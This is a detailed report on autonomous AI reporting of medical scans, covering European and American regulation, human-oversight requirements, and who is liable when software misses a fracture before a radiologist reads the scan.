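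Professional and public opinion also favours keeping a human reader. In *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, the Royal College of Radiologists and the professional bodies for radiographers and medical physicists agree that AI must enhance clinical expertise and not replace it. Nash and colleagues cite a College survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. The National Commission heard from more than 12,000 people and found that public support depended on meaningful human oversight.

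### What a European certificate permits

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It belongs in Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the manufacturer's evidence and quality controls before the product can carry a CE mark.

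ChestLink is certified for autonomous reporting and Annalise's software for decision support, but both certificates are in Class IIb. The class reflects how much harm an error could do. The software's intended use determines whether it may report without a radiologist, so a hospital that checks only the class could buy the wrong product.

A hospital that changes the software's intended use may also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This could apply to the Norwegian fracture services, because BoneView is authorised only for decision support. They can reasonably argue that they use it that way if the radiographer assesses the image and can have the patient wait for a doctor, as Vestfold's written rules require. That argument is much weaker if the radiographer lacks the time or training to disagree with the software.

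### Who may report a scan in Europe?

A CE mark allows a company to sell its product across the EU, but member states remain responsible for organising their own health services. They must also apply the EU's 2013 directive on radiation safety, which the UK implemented through IR(ME)R. Under the directive, a practitioner must take clinical responsibility for every medical exposure, and this responsibility includes evaluating the result. Each country decides which professionals qualify as practitioners.

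As a result, hospitals with the same certified product can have different rights to use it autonomously. For ChestLink, the obstacle is the hospital's understanding of the law in Leiden and a reimbursement rule in Lithuania. A company that wants hospitals to use its software autonomously may therefore have to persuade health ministries and insurers one country at a time.

Countries could also disagree about what clinical responsibility involves. A doctor might approve an AI system, set its operating threshold and audit a sample of its reports, but never see a particular patient's scan. The directive does not specify whether that doctor has evaluated the result of that patient's exposure. For now, a hospital would be unwise to assume that this oversight is enough without written confirmation from its national regulator.

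The EU's version of Article 22 still applies. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A similar argument could apply in medicine. If a radiographer nearly always follows the AI, their involvement may not be enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

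The AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems on top of device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that these systems include AI medical devices. In general, the rules apply if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for ChestLink.

Under Article 14 of the Act, manufacturers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

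Neither article requires a person to approve every result before it takes effect. The oversight required depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medical scans. Periodic supervision could therefore satisfy the Act if staff can intervene. A hospital would struggle to show that they can if nobody on the night shift has the authority to switch off the AI.

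The European Union postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

Manufacturers had wanted more than a delay. According to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe had asked for medical devices to follow device law alone, with the AI Act's requirements built into that law. Machinery makers got such an arrangement, but medical device makers did not.

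However, the Omnibus could reduce what manufacturers have to do. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection, so that certain AI Act requirements can be limited. The Commission may limit manufacturers' duty to design systems for human oversight, but not hospitals' duty to assign trained people to oversee them. If it uses this power for medical devices, hospitals could have to do more of the practical work of oversight.

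The high-risk rules also exempt a model if the company sells its first unit before 2 August 2028, but only until the model's design changes significantly. ChestLink and Vara's software could therefore stay exempt for some time, although AI companies often update their products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may matter for public hospitals.

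The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applies. Hospitals must support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably meet this duty with a short course that would not prepare a radiographer to challenge a wrong fracture result.

The rules may change again. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) describes a separate proposal of 16 December 2025 that would simplify device law and could exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements.

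### Why the FDA refused to relax its review

In the United States, the FDA authorises a device for an intended use, but it does not generally regulate how an individual doctor practises. In 2018 it authorised an autonomous diagnostic product outside radiology, IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. Radiology products have more limited roles. For example, clinicians may not use the results of the triage software for abdominal CT as a diagnosis.

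Most of these products reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of the AI company Harrison.ai to waive part of this process. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the change would have let a company with an earlier clearance for radiology AI study new products after their release instead of applying for clearance beforehand. The petition covered software for triage, for detecting and diagnosing disease, and for analysing images.

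The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption for radiology AI on 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. Carey summarises the agency's 16-page response in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA did not accept that one clearance proves a company can develop the next product safely. It had examined all the clearances for one type of detection or diagnosis software over several years. Reviewers had put every application on hold, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies already had an authorisation for similar software.

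This is strong evidence that review changes what companies submit, but weaker evidence that the products were dangerous, since all of them eventually received clearance. A hold may mean the software performed badly, or the company had not tested it on enough suitable patients.

The FDA also objected that software that finds a suspicious spot needs a different kind of evaluation from software that judges whether a spot chosen by a radiologist is cancer. The petition would have let companies decide how much monitoring their products needed after release, but it gave the FDA no way to assess each plan.

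According to the petition, radiologists would readily detect changes that made the software less safe, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis may not be known before a wrong result harms the patient. With a mammogram, for instance, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software's warning was right. If the FDA does not trust this safeguard when a radiologist looks at every image, it is unlikely to accept occasional audits as a substitute for testing before release.

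The American College of Radiology also had doubts about the petition. Its chief executive, Dana Smetherman, said members were concerned that companies with little regulatory experience might misjudge which products were exempt, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

The FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans instead. A company describes future updates in a plan, and once the FDA has approved it, the company can make those updates without a new application each time. Harrison.ai welcomed these plans in its response, *Closing the AI innovation gap*. The plans make it easier to improve software, but they do not allow a triage product to report scans on its own.

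### American rules on who may read a scan

Even if the FDA authorised software to clear mammograms, a hospital could not use it under current law without a physician reading the scans too. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and its regulations require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and each report must name that physician. The physician needs a medical licence and specific training, and generally must read at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified.

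Radiologists could fall below that minimum if AI removed most of the normal mammograms from their workload. Suppose a radiologist reads 3,000 mammograms a year and the AI leaves only 10% of them. The radiologist would then read 600 in two years and no longer qualify. A hospital would have to assign the work to fewer radiologists or have its radiologists also read some of the mammograms the AI had cleared.

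Federal rules are less strict about who reads other scans. Medicare's conditions for hospitals require a radiologist to interpret only the examinations that the hospital's medical staff decide need a radiologist's expertise. The radiologist or other practitioner who interprets a scan must sign the report. An emergency doctor may therefore read an X-ray and treat the patient before a radiologist sees it, with or without AI.

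Medicare generally pays one fee for producing the image and another for a physician's interpretation. If software reported a scan without a physician, the hospital would save a radiologist's time but lose the interpretation fee.

Medicare's rules can also discourage delayed full review. Medicare normally pays for only one interpretation of an emergency department X-ray, the one that contributed to the patient's treatment. If an emergency doctor writes a full interpretation at night and bills for it, Medicare may treat the radiologist's reading the next morning as quality control and not pay for it separately. It can pay for a second interpretation in unusual circumstances, such as when it changes the diagnosis. Hospitals would have to agree beforehand on which doctor bills.

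State law generally restricts diagnosis to licensed professionals, and software cannot hold a medical licence. A state could create an exception, but this would not remove the federal requirement that a physician interpret mammograms, or oblige Medicare to pay. Autonomous reporting in an American hospital therefore needs the agreement of several authorities that can act separately.

### What radiologists' organisations want

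In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA not to create a route to market for autonomous radiology AI until supervised AI was in wider use and had proved safe. They were concerned that algorithms often performed poorly on new groups of patients and that nobody had a reliable way to check them over time. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that their letter covered software that identifies normal scans, so it would have applied to products such as ChestLink.

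Supervised AI is now much more common. About half of American radiologists use AI in some form, according to the radiologist Rishi Seth. Evidence on monitoring has improved less, as Gefter pointed out in the 2025 debate on chest X-rays. The letter no longer accurately describes how widely hospitals use AI, but its concern about checking performance over time remains valid.

The 2020 letter recommended starting autonomous reading with software that measures signs of chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, on scans taken for other reasons. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the information gets lost in the report. An error in these measurements would usually do less immediate harm than a missed perforation at night.

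The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has issued position statements on autonomous and generative AI. In AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*, the college's president, John Slavotinek, accepts that AI can reduce workloads and backlogs but asks members to supervise it closely and continuously. This is stricter than an occasional audit, but it could still mean monitoring the system without reading each scan before the AI's result takes effect.

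The council draft of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* would limit clinical use of AI to licensed physicians who could do the same work without it and who can judge whether its output is valid. The American College of Radiology (ACR) prepared the draft with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The adopted wording may differ, and the College does not intend its practice parameters to set a legal standard.

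If hospitals followed this definition, they could not use AI for many of the night-time tasks where it seems most attractive. An emergency doctor who cannot interpret an abdominal CT scan would not qualify to use AI that interprets one. A Norwegian radiographer, however skilled at reading fractures, would not qualify either, because they are not a physician. The definition protects patients from users who cannot recognise the AI's mistakes, but it would also prevent hospitals from using AI to provide a skill their staff lack.

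A less restrictive rule could let such a doctor use the AI for certain urgent decisions while a radiologist was available by phone. The doctor would need to know which findings the software covers and when not to rely on a negative result. This rule seems more practical for a small hospital at night, provided the hospital can show that patients do at least as well as they would if they waited for a radiologist.

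### The New York proposal

Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, wants the law to change. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that he told a conference that the hospital system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation permitted. He also said that AI was now better than humans at finding breast cancers.

Some evidence supports the claim about accuracy. Google's AI found more cancers than the first human reader in the earlier British data, although it would have recalled far too many women in London before researchers changed its thresholds. Neither result shows how many cancers radiologists would have found among the mammograms that New York's AI would clear.

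Seth argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that Katz treats radiology as image analysis alone. A radiologist also uses a patient's history and earlier scans to decide what a finding means for that patient. Seth is chief medical innovation officer at Rad AI, which develops AI for radiologists, so he has a commercial interest in radiologists remaining its customers.

Seth's argument about judgement is stronger for a complicated CT scan than for a screening mammogram, where the main decision is whether to call the woman back. Radiologists compare mammograms with earlier ones, but software could in principle do that too. Seth also notes that radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs. This weakens the financial case for replacing them, but matters little to a hospital that cannot recruit enough radiologists at any salary it can afford.

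Seth also objects that removing the radiologist would leave it unclear who was responsible for an error, because software companies disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Yet he thinks autonomous interpretation will very likely become viable once researchers have tested it in varied clinical settings and lawmakers have settled how to regulate it and who is accountable. He and Katz disagree mainly about whether AI is ready now.

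New York's hospitals cannot decide on their own to let AI read mammograms without a physician. Both the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the FDA's regulations require a physician to interpret them, so Congress would probably have to change the law.

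## Who is liable when the AI misses something before a radiologist looks?

A hospital that follows every rule on medical AI may still have to compensate a patient whose fracture the software missed. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published judgment on such a case, so lawyers apply the general law on careless treatment and defective products. Under that law, the patient usually has a stronger claim against the hospital than against the radiologist who reads the scan the next morning.

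Suppose a 72-year-old woman falls at home and has her hip X-rayed at 2 a.m. The AI marks the X-ray as normal. The emergency doctor examines her, sees no fracture either and sends her home. At 6 a.m. she gets out of bed, and her thigh bone gives way at a crack near the top. At 9 a.m. a radiologist reads the X-ray and finds the crack. If surgeons had known about the crack during the night, they could have fixed the bone with screws, but now they have to replace part of her hip.

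The table roughly outlines her claims in this case and three variations. National laws differ, and the details of each case matter a lot.

| What happened | Radiologist | Emergency doctor | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI missed the crack and the radiologist found it at 9 a.m. | Very weak | Depends on the examination | Good if its safeguards were poor | Possible if the software was defective |
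| The radiologist missed it too, and the bone gave way two days later | Possible | Depends on the examination | Good if the radiologist was careless | Possible if the software was defective |
| The AI's report was final and nobody sampled the scan | Very weak | Depends on the examination | Good if it knew of similar misses | Better if it sold the software for autonomous use |
| The AI flagged the crack and nobody was watching | Weak, unless on call | Good if the flag was on the screen | Very good | Weak, unless the alert failed |

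### The crack found at 9 a.m.

Negligence is carelessness that the law requires someone to pay for. The patient generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes these requirements as common to American and German law. The standard is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the circumstances, so a wrong diagnosis is not always negligent.

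The fall caused the crack, so the woman can claim only for the harm the delay added, such as the larger operation and slower recovery. She also has to show that proper care would probably have prevented that extra harm. If the crack was so faint that a careful radiologist would have missed it at 2 a.m., it won't help her to prove that the hospital should have had one on duty.

The radiologist first saw the X-ray three hours after the bone gave way, so the late reading did not cause the injury. It would be different if the radiologist had found the crack at nine and told nobody, and the bone had then given way at noon. A radiologist who approved the software despite poor test results might also have been negligent, although the woman would normally bring that claim against the hospital.

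Her claim against the emergency doctor depends mainly on the examination. X-rays can miss a cracked hip, so a patient who cannot put weight on the leg after a fall normally needs a CT or MRI scan even if the X-ray looks normal. If the doctor sent her home when she could not put weight on the leg, the AI's result would not excuse that decision. If she walked fairly comfortably and the crack was hard to see, the doctor has a much better defence.

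One of the two ways a hospital can be liable is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for its employees' negligence at work. In Britain, an NHS trust normally pays for its doctors' mistakes this way. Many American emergency doctors and radiologists work for separate companies, so the hospital may dispute that it is responsible for them.

A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it chose unsuitable software, never tested it on local patients or had no safe plan for the night. The woman's lawyers would ask why the hospital allowed patients to be discharged after a hip X-ray that no radiologist had read, when a missed hip fracture can do so much harm in a few hours. The hospital may have used AI because it was short of radiologists, but it would still have to explain why it made no exception for hips. If a radiographer had sent her home, as can happen at Vestre Viken,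 the hospital would also have to justify letting a radiographer make that decision.

The hospital's best argument may be that patients did better with the AI than they had before, when emergency doctors read X-rays alone. It needs data on missed fractures and recalls to support this. The same data could help the woman if they showed that the AI often missed cracked hips. But a hospital that avoided collecting the data would have trouble proving that it had monitored the software properly.

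### Tool, assistant or autonomous reader?

As long as the law on autonomous AI stays ambiguous, vendors, radiologists and hospitals cannot reliably assess their liability for it, according to Mezrich, in *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) a Pipe Dream?*. Jonathan Mezrich, a radiologist and lawyer at Yale, distinguishes three roles for AI, which Health Imaging summarises:

- A tool is an instrument of the radiologist, who makes the final decision and answers for any mistake.
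- A supervised assistant is more like a trainee, and the radiologist answers for its mistakes as a supervisor.
- An autonomous reader works without either, and the hospital or clinic that runs it is responsible. Lawyers call this enterprise liability.

None of these roles quite fits the AI that read the X-ray at 2 a.m. No radiologist was using or supervising it, and the radiologist who came in at nine could not undo a decision made seven hours earlier. The AI was formally the emergency doctor's tool, but in practice it came close to being an autonomous reader, because the doctor could not interpret the X-ray as well as a radiologist and so had little basis for overruling it.

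Experts also disagree about who should be liable for the mistakes of an autonomous AI reader. Mezrich would hold the hospital or clinic liable, but *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* assigns liability to the developer if the hospital used the tool correctly. Manufacturers' instructions typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision. Nash and colleagues doubt that this could apply to autonomous AI, since no professional makes the decision. Japan's health ministry avoided the problem in 2018 by defining AI strictly as a tool and leaving final responsibility for the diagnosis with the doctor, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*.

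A patient cannot sue the software itself, because it is not a legal person. Even if she could, a court would need a standard for judging the software. Reed Smith's *Will the legal system's response help or hinder the development of AI* asks whether that standard would be a "reasonably prudent algorithm", and which expert could testify about one. A court can much more easily ask whether the hospital used the software carefully or the manufacturer sold a defective product.

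### If the radiologist misses it too

Suppose the bone holds at first, the radiologist also calls the X-ray normal at 9 a.m., and the bone gives way two days later. A correct reading by the radiologist could have prevented the injury, so the woman may have a claim against the radiologist and, through vicarious liability, the hospital. If the bone had already given way at six, the radiologist's miss would matter only if it delayed her treatment further.

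She still has to prove that the miss was negligent. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once jurors have been shown an abnormality, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist could reasonably have missed it. A fairer test would reduce this hindsight bias by mixing her X-ray with others and showing them to radiologists who do not know what happened. If half of them miss the crack, the first radiologist probably made an understandable mistake.

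The radiologist might also blame automation bias, since the AI's "normal" result was on the screen. This may explain the miss, but the radiologist's job was to check that result. Automation bias is a better argument against the hospital. If managers knew that radiologists miss more when they see the AI's answer first, the woman could argue that the managers should have hidden the answer until the radiologist had read the X-ray.

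### If nobody sampled the scan

Now suppose the AI's report was final, the hospital re-read only 5% of its normal results, and the woman's X-ray was not in the sample. The bone again gives way two days later. No radiologist saw her X-ray, so she has no claim for a negligent reading.

She would struggle to win by arguing that the hospital should have audited more scans, because civil courts generally ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Even if the hospital should have re-read 20% of the scans, there was an 80% chance that the larger sample would still have left hers out. She would instead have to prove that a radiologist should have read every hip X-ray, or that the hospital should already have stopped using the AI for hips.

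The second argument would be strong if earlier audits had found several missed hip fractures and the hospital had changed nothing. In a country where the law requires a person to evaluate every scan, breaking that rule would also support her claim.

If the manufacturer sold the software for autonomous reporting, it cannot argue that a radiologist should have caught the error. If it sold the software only as decision support, it will blame the hospital for going beyond that intended use.

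### If the AI flagged the crack and nobody was watching

In the last variation, the AI flags the fracture at 2:03 a.m., but the alert goes to a queue that nobody opens until 8 a.m. Because the software detected the fracture, the woman has little reason to sue its maker unless the alert failed to arrive or the screen hid it.

The hospital has hardly any defence, because it installed a warning system and gave nobody the job of responding at night. The software's log would show when the warning arrived, and a radiologist can confirm that it was right. The emergency doctor may also be liable if the warning appeared on their screen, but not if it went only to the radiologists' system. An on-call radiologist who had agreed to answer warnings and ignored this one would be liable too, but an off-duty radiologist would not.

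### When is a miss a defect?

Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's new rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive or Directive 2024/2853. They explicitly cover software, including AI, whether it runs at the hospital or on a remote server.

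Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed fracture does not prove a defect. Software with a sensitivity of 91% misses nine of every 100 fractures, so the manufacturer can argue that the woman's fracture was one of the nine. She would have a better case if the software missed far more hip fractures than its documentation stated, or if an update had made it worse.

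Her lawyers could also make a more ambitious argument under Article 7, by comparing the AI to a smoke alarm. The directive uses smoke alarms as an example of products whose very purpose is to prevent damage, and courts must consider whether such products failed to do so. But every fracture detector misses some fractures, while nobody expects a smoke alarm to miss one fire in eleven. No court has yet decided how far the comparison applies.

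Courts must also consider any reasonably foreseeable use, so a label saying "decision support only" may not protect the manufacturer. Vestre Viken's supplier, Philips, has publicised how the trust sends patients home without waiting for a radiologist. A supplier that has done this would struggle to argue that the use was unforeseeable. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

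The woman must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the score her X-ray received, the software version and reports of similar misses from other hospitals. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

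If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the software broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the woman may have to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. Machine learning and innovative medical devices are among the directive's examples of such complexity. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

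The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. It can normally argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control, such as one that made the AI perform worse.

The hospital's mistakes do not reduce what the manufacturer owes the woman. If she lost €60,000 and both were at fault, she could claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. The instructions that make the user responsible for every decision cannot remove this right, because Article 15 bans contract terms that limit liability towards the injured person.

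A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it develops AI for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a product and puts it into service. Retraining the software on the hospital's own X-rays might be a substantial modification, but choosing one of the threshold settings the company offers probably would not be, because the company has already considered those settings.

### Which countries are ready for the directive?

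The directive applies to products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026. ChestLink and BoneView went on sale years earlier, so the 1985 rules will still cover many existing installations. Those rules left it unclear whether software counted as a product. However, a substantial modification or update after 9 December 2026 may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A hospital may therefore need to know both when it bought the software and which version read a patient's scan.

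Countries also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, so at least four countries are ready. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

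Until a country puts the directive into national law, an injured patient there generally cannot rely on it against a private company. The new laws will also differ slightly between countries. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts make it easier to qualify for help with proving technical points.

The German law goes further on evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators, to disclose evidence. A woman suing only the manufacturer could presumably ask for the hospital's records too.

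The directive does not help a patient prove that a hospital was negligent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

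Italy has since filled part of the gap with a decree that took effect on 30 September 2026. Courts can now order a hospital to disclose AI logs and information on human oversight, as Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes. If an organisation breaks a duty under the AI Act and the patient suffers harm, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the organisation proves otherwise. The patient can also sue the liability insurer directly. The presumption may do little for patients at first, because most of the AI Act's duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

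In the UK, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the final recommendations are due in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to change the law. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU directive anyway, but had made no significant progress by September, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

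American malpractice law still holds doctors accountable whether or not they used AI. In AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), the law professor Brian Sheppard says software companies typically face little legal risk, which leaves practitioners in hospitals "holding the bag".

### How mock jurors assign blame

Michael Bernstein of Brown University, Sheppard and colleagues tested how AI affects ordinary people's judgments of radiologists. In their first experiment, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, and in the others the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

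A second experiment tested the order of reading. All 282 participants read about a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist disagreed. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

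The table shows the brain bleed results from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often its normal results were wrong | About 33% |
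| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| *Second experiment* | |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% |

Jurors were much harder on a radiologist who had contradicted a correct AI. Bernstein suspects that many people think AI is always right, which would explain why jurors were more lenient once they knew its error rate. The extra blame almost disappeared when the radiologist had first read the scan without AI, even though the conclusion was just as wrong. It is unknown whether this would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026), which is the situation most relevant to a morning review.

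In both experiments, a radiologist had read the scan before the harm occurred, so the results do not show whom jurors would blame if a hospital had sent the woman home before any radiologist looked. Vestre Viken's finding that about 6% of BoneView's negative results were wrong could help a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI, but hurt a hospital that knew the risk and sent patients home anyway.

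A different line of research is somewhat reassuring for the emergency doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

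When the AI's advice matched standard care, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. The Americans' average ratings out of 7 were 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting, and the German doctors' were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended unusual care, whether the doctor followed the advice made no clear difference to the ratings. However, the case involved a chemotherapy dose, which a cancer doctor is qualified to judge. Jurors may be less forgiving of an emergency doctor who could not interpret a scan and so relied on AI.

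### Lawsuits so far

Carey reports in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that legal questions about AI in radiology remain largely unanswered. No publicly known lawsuit appears to concern a scan that AI cleared before a radiologist looked. Patients do sue over similar delays caused by people. AuntMinnie's *Maine couple sues radiologist for overlooking warning sign of stroke* describes a claim that a scan showed a possible clot nine hours before a man's stroke and that the radiologist did not tell other staff. The article does not mention AI.

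That stroke happened in May 2023 and the lawsuit made the news three years later, so claims over AI errors in 2025 or 2026 may not have surfaced yet. In the American county that Berlin studied, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after it was introduced, the first over CT came after eight years, and the first over MRI after four. ChestLink has had its European certificate for less than five years, and few hospitals let it report alone.

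Most claims against radiologists end before trial, and settlements are often confidential. In Norway, where many patients are sent home based on an AI reading, an injured patient normally applies to a public compensation scheme instead of suing. The lack of court judgments is therefore weak evidence that nobody has been harmed or compensated.

### Should the manufacturer pay?

The American Medical Association supports making manufacturers liable when their AI works autonomously, and the maker of the autonomous eye test IDx-DR has said it accepts liability for the device's diagnoses. A manufacturer knows its software best and can correct an error for every hospital at once. In *From resistance to reliance*, four of 18 radiologists thought developers should be accountable, particularly for unsupervised AI, while nine were willing to take full responsibility themselves.

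A company could put its promise in an indemnity, a contract term under which it repays the hospital for claims. The hospital should check the exclusions, because if the indemnity covers only the software's intended use, the company may refuse to pay when a hospital has sent patients home based on the result of a decision-support tool. A small company may also be unable to pay several large claims unless it has insurance.

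The cost of that insurance is hard to predict. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the remote-reading company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist faces about one malpractice claim for every 100,000 studies. If AI attracted claims at the same rate and each cost an invented figure of $400,000, insurance would cost at least $4 a scan. At five times that rate it would cost $20, which could cancel much of the saving from not having a radiologist read a normal X-ray. Insurers have long records of claims against radiologists but almost none for autonomous AI, so they may charge extra for the uncertainty.

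Another objection is that hospitals also cause errors that a company cannot control, such as a badly positioned X-ray or a flag that nobody reads. Iong also points out that if an AI keeps learning after the sale, its developer may argue that an error came from what it learned later (*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Under the new EU directive, that argument would not help a developer who still controls the software. Sheppard expects software companies to become better at protecting themselves from liability, so they may not accept liability unless the law or their customers require it.

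### Should the hospital pay?

Iong proposes that clinicians remain responsible for AI that assists them, and that hospitals and other organisations take on more liability as the AI becomes more autonomous. Under a related idea, the non-delegable duty, a hospital cannot hand its duty of care to a machine any more than to an outside company. The woman could then claim from the hospital without working out whether the software, the doctor or the night-time arrangements had failed.

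This is simple for patients, and it gives hospitals a reason to choose and monitor the AI carefully. But a hospital cannot inspect how a commercial model works or repair it, and might avoid useful software for fear of claims. The smallest hospitals, which struggle most to staff nights, could least afford the claims. An indemnity from the manufacturer would ease this, because the hospital could pay the patient and then recover the money for errors caused by the software.

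Experts from Penn Medicine and Harvard have suggested changing the standard of care instead, so that AI routinely gives the first interpretation and radiologists then read the scan themselves. They argue that this would reduce the burden on individual doctors, according to Health Imaging. The change would help the radiologist who reads the scan in the morning, but it would not settle who pays for an injury that happened before that reading.

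### Should a no-fault fund pay?

Under a no-fault scheme, a public or industry fund compensates injured patients without anyone having to prove negligence. The Nordic countries and New Zealand have such schemes for medical injuries, though their rules on which injuries qualify differ. The Product Liability Directive also allows countries to use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when nobody is liable for a defective product or the liable company is insolvent. Germany's parliament has asked the government to examine a privately funded scheme for product liability claims, but the request is not binding.

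A fund would suit cases like the woman's, where she lost part of her hip even though the doctor may have acted reasonably and the software may have performed as advertised. But somebody would have to decide whether the delay or the original fall caused her injury, and the payments might be lower than court awards. If every company and hospital paid the same amount, those with unsafe systems would have less reason to improve them. The fund could charge more to those whose scans led to more successful claims, but this would require companies and hospitals to record which software version read each scan and what happened to the patient.
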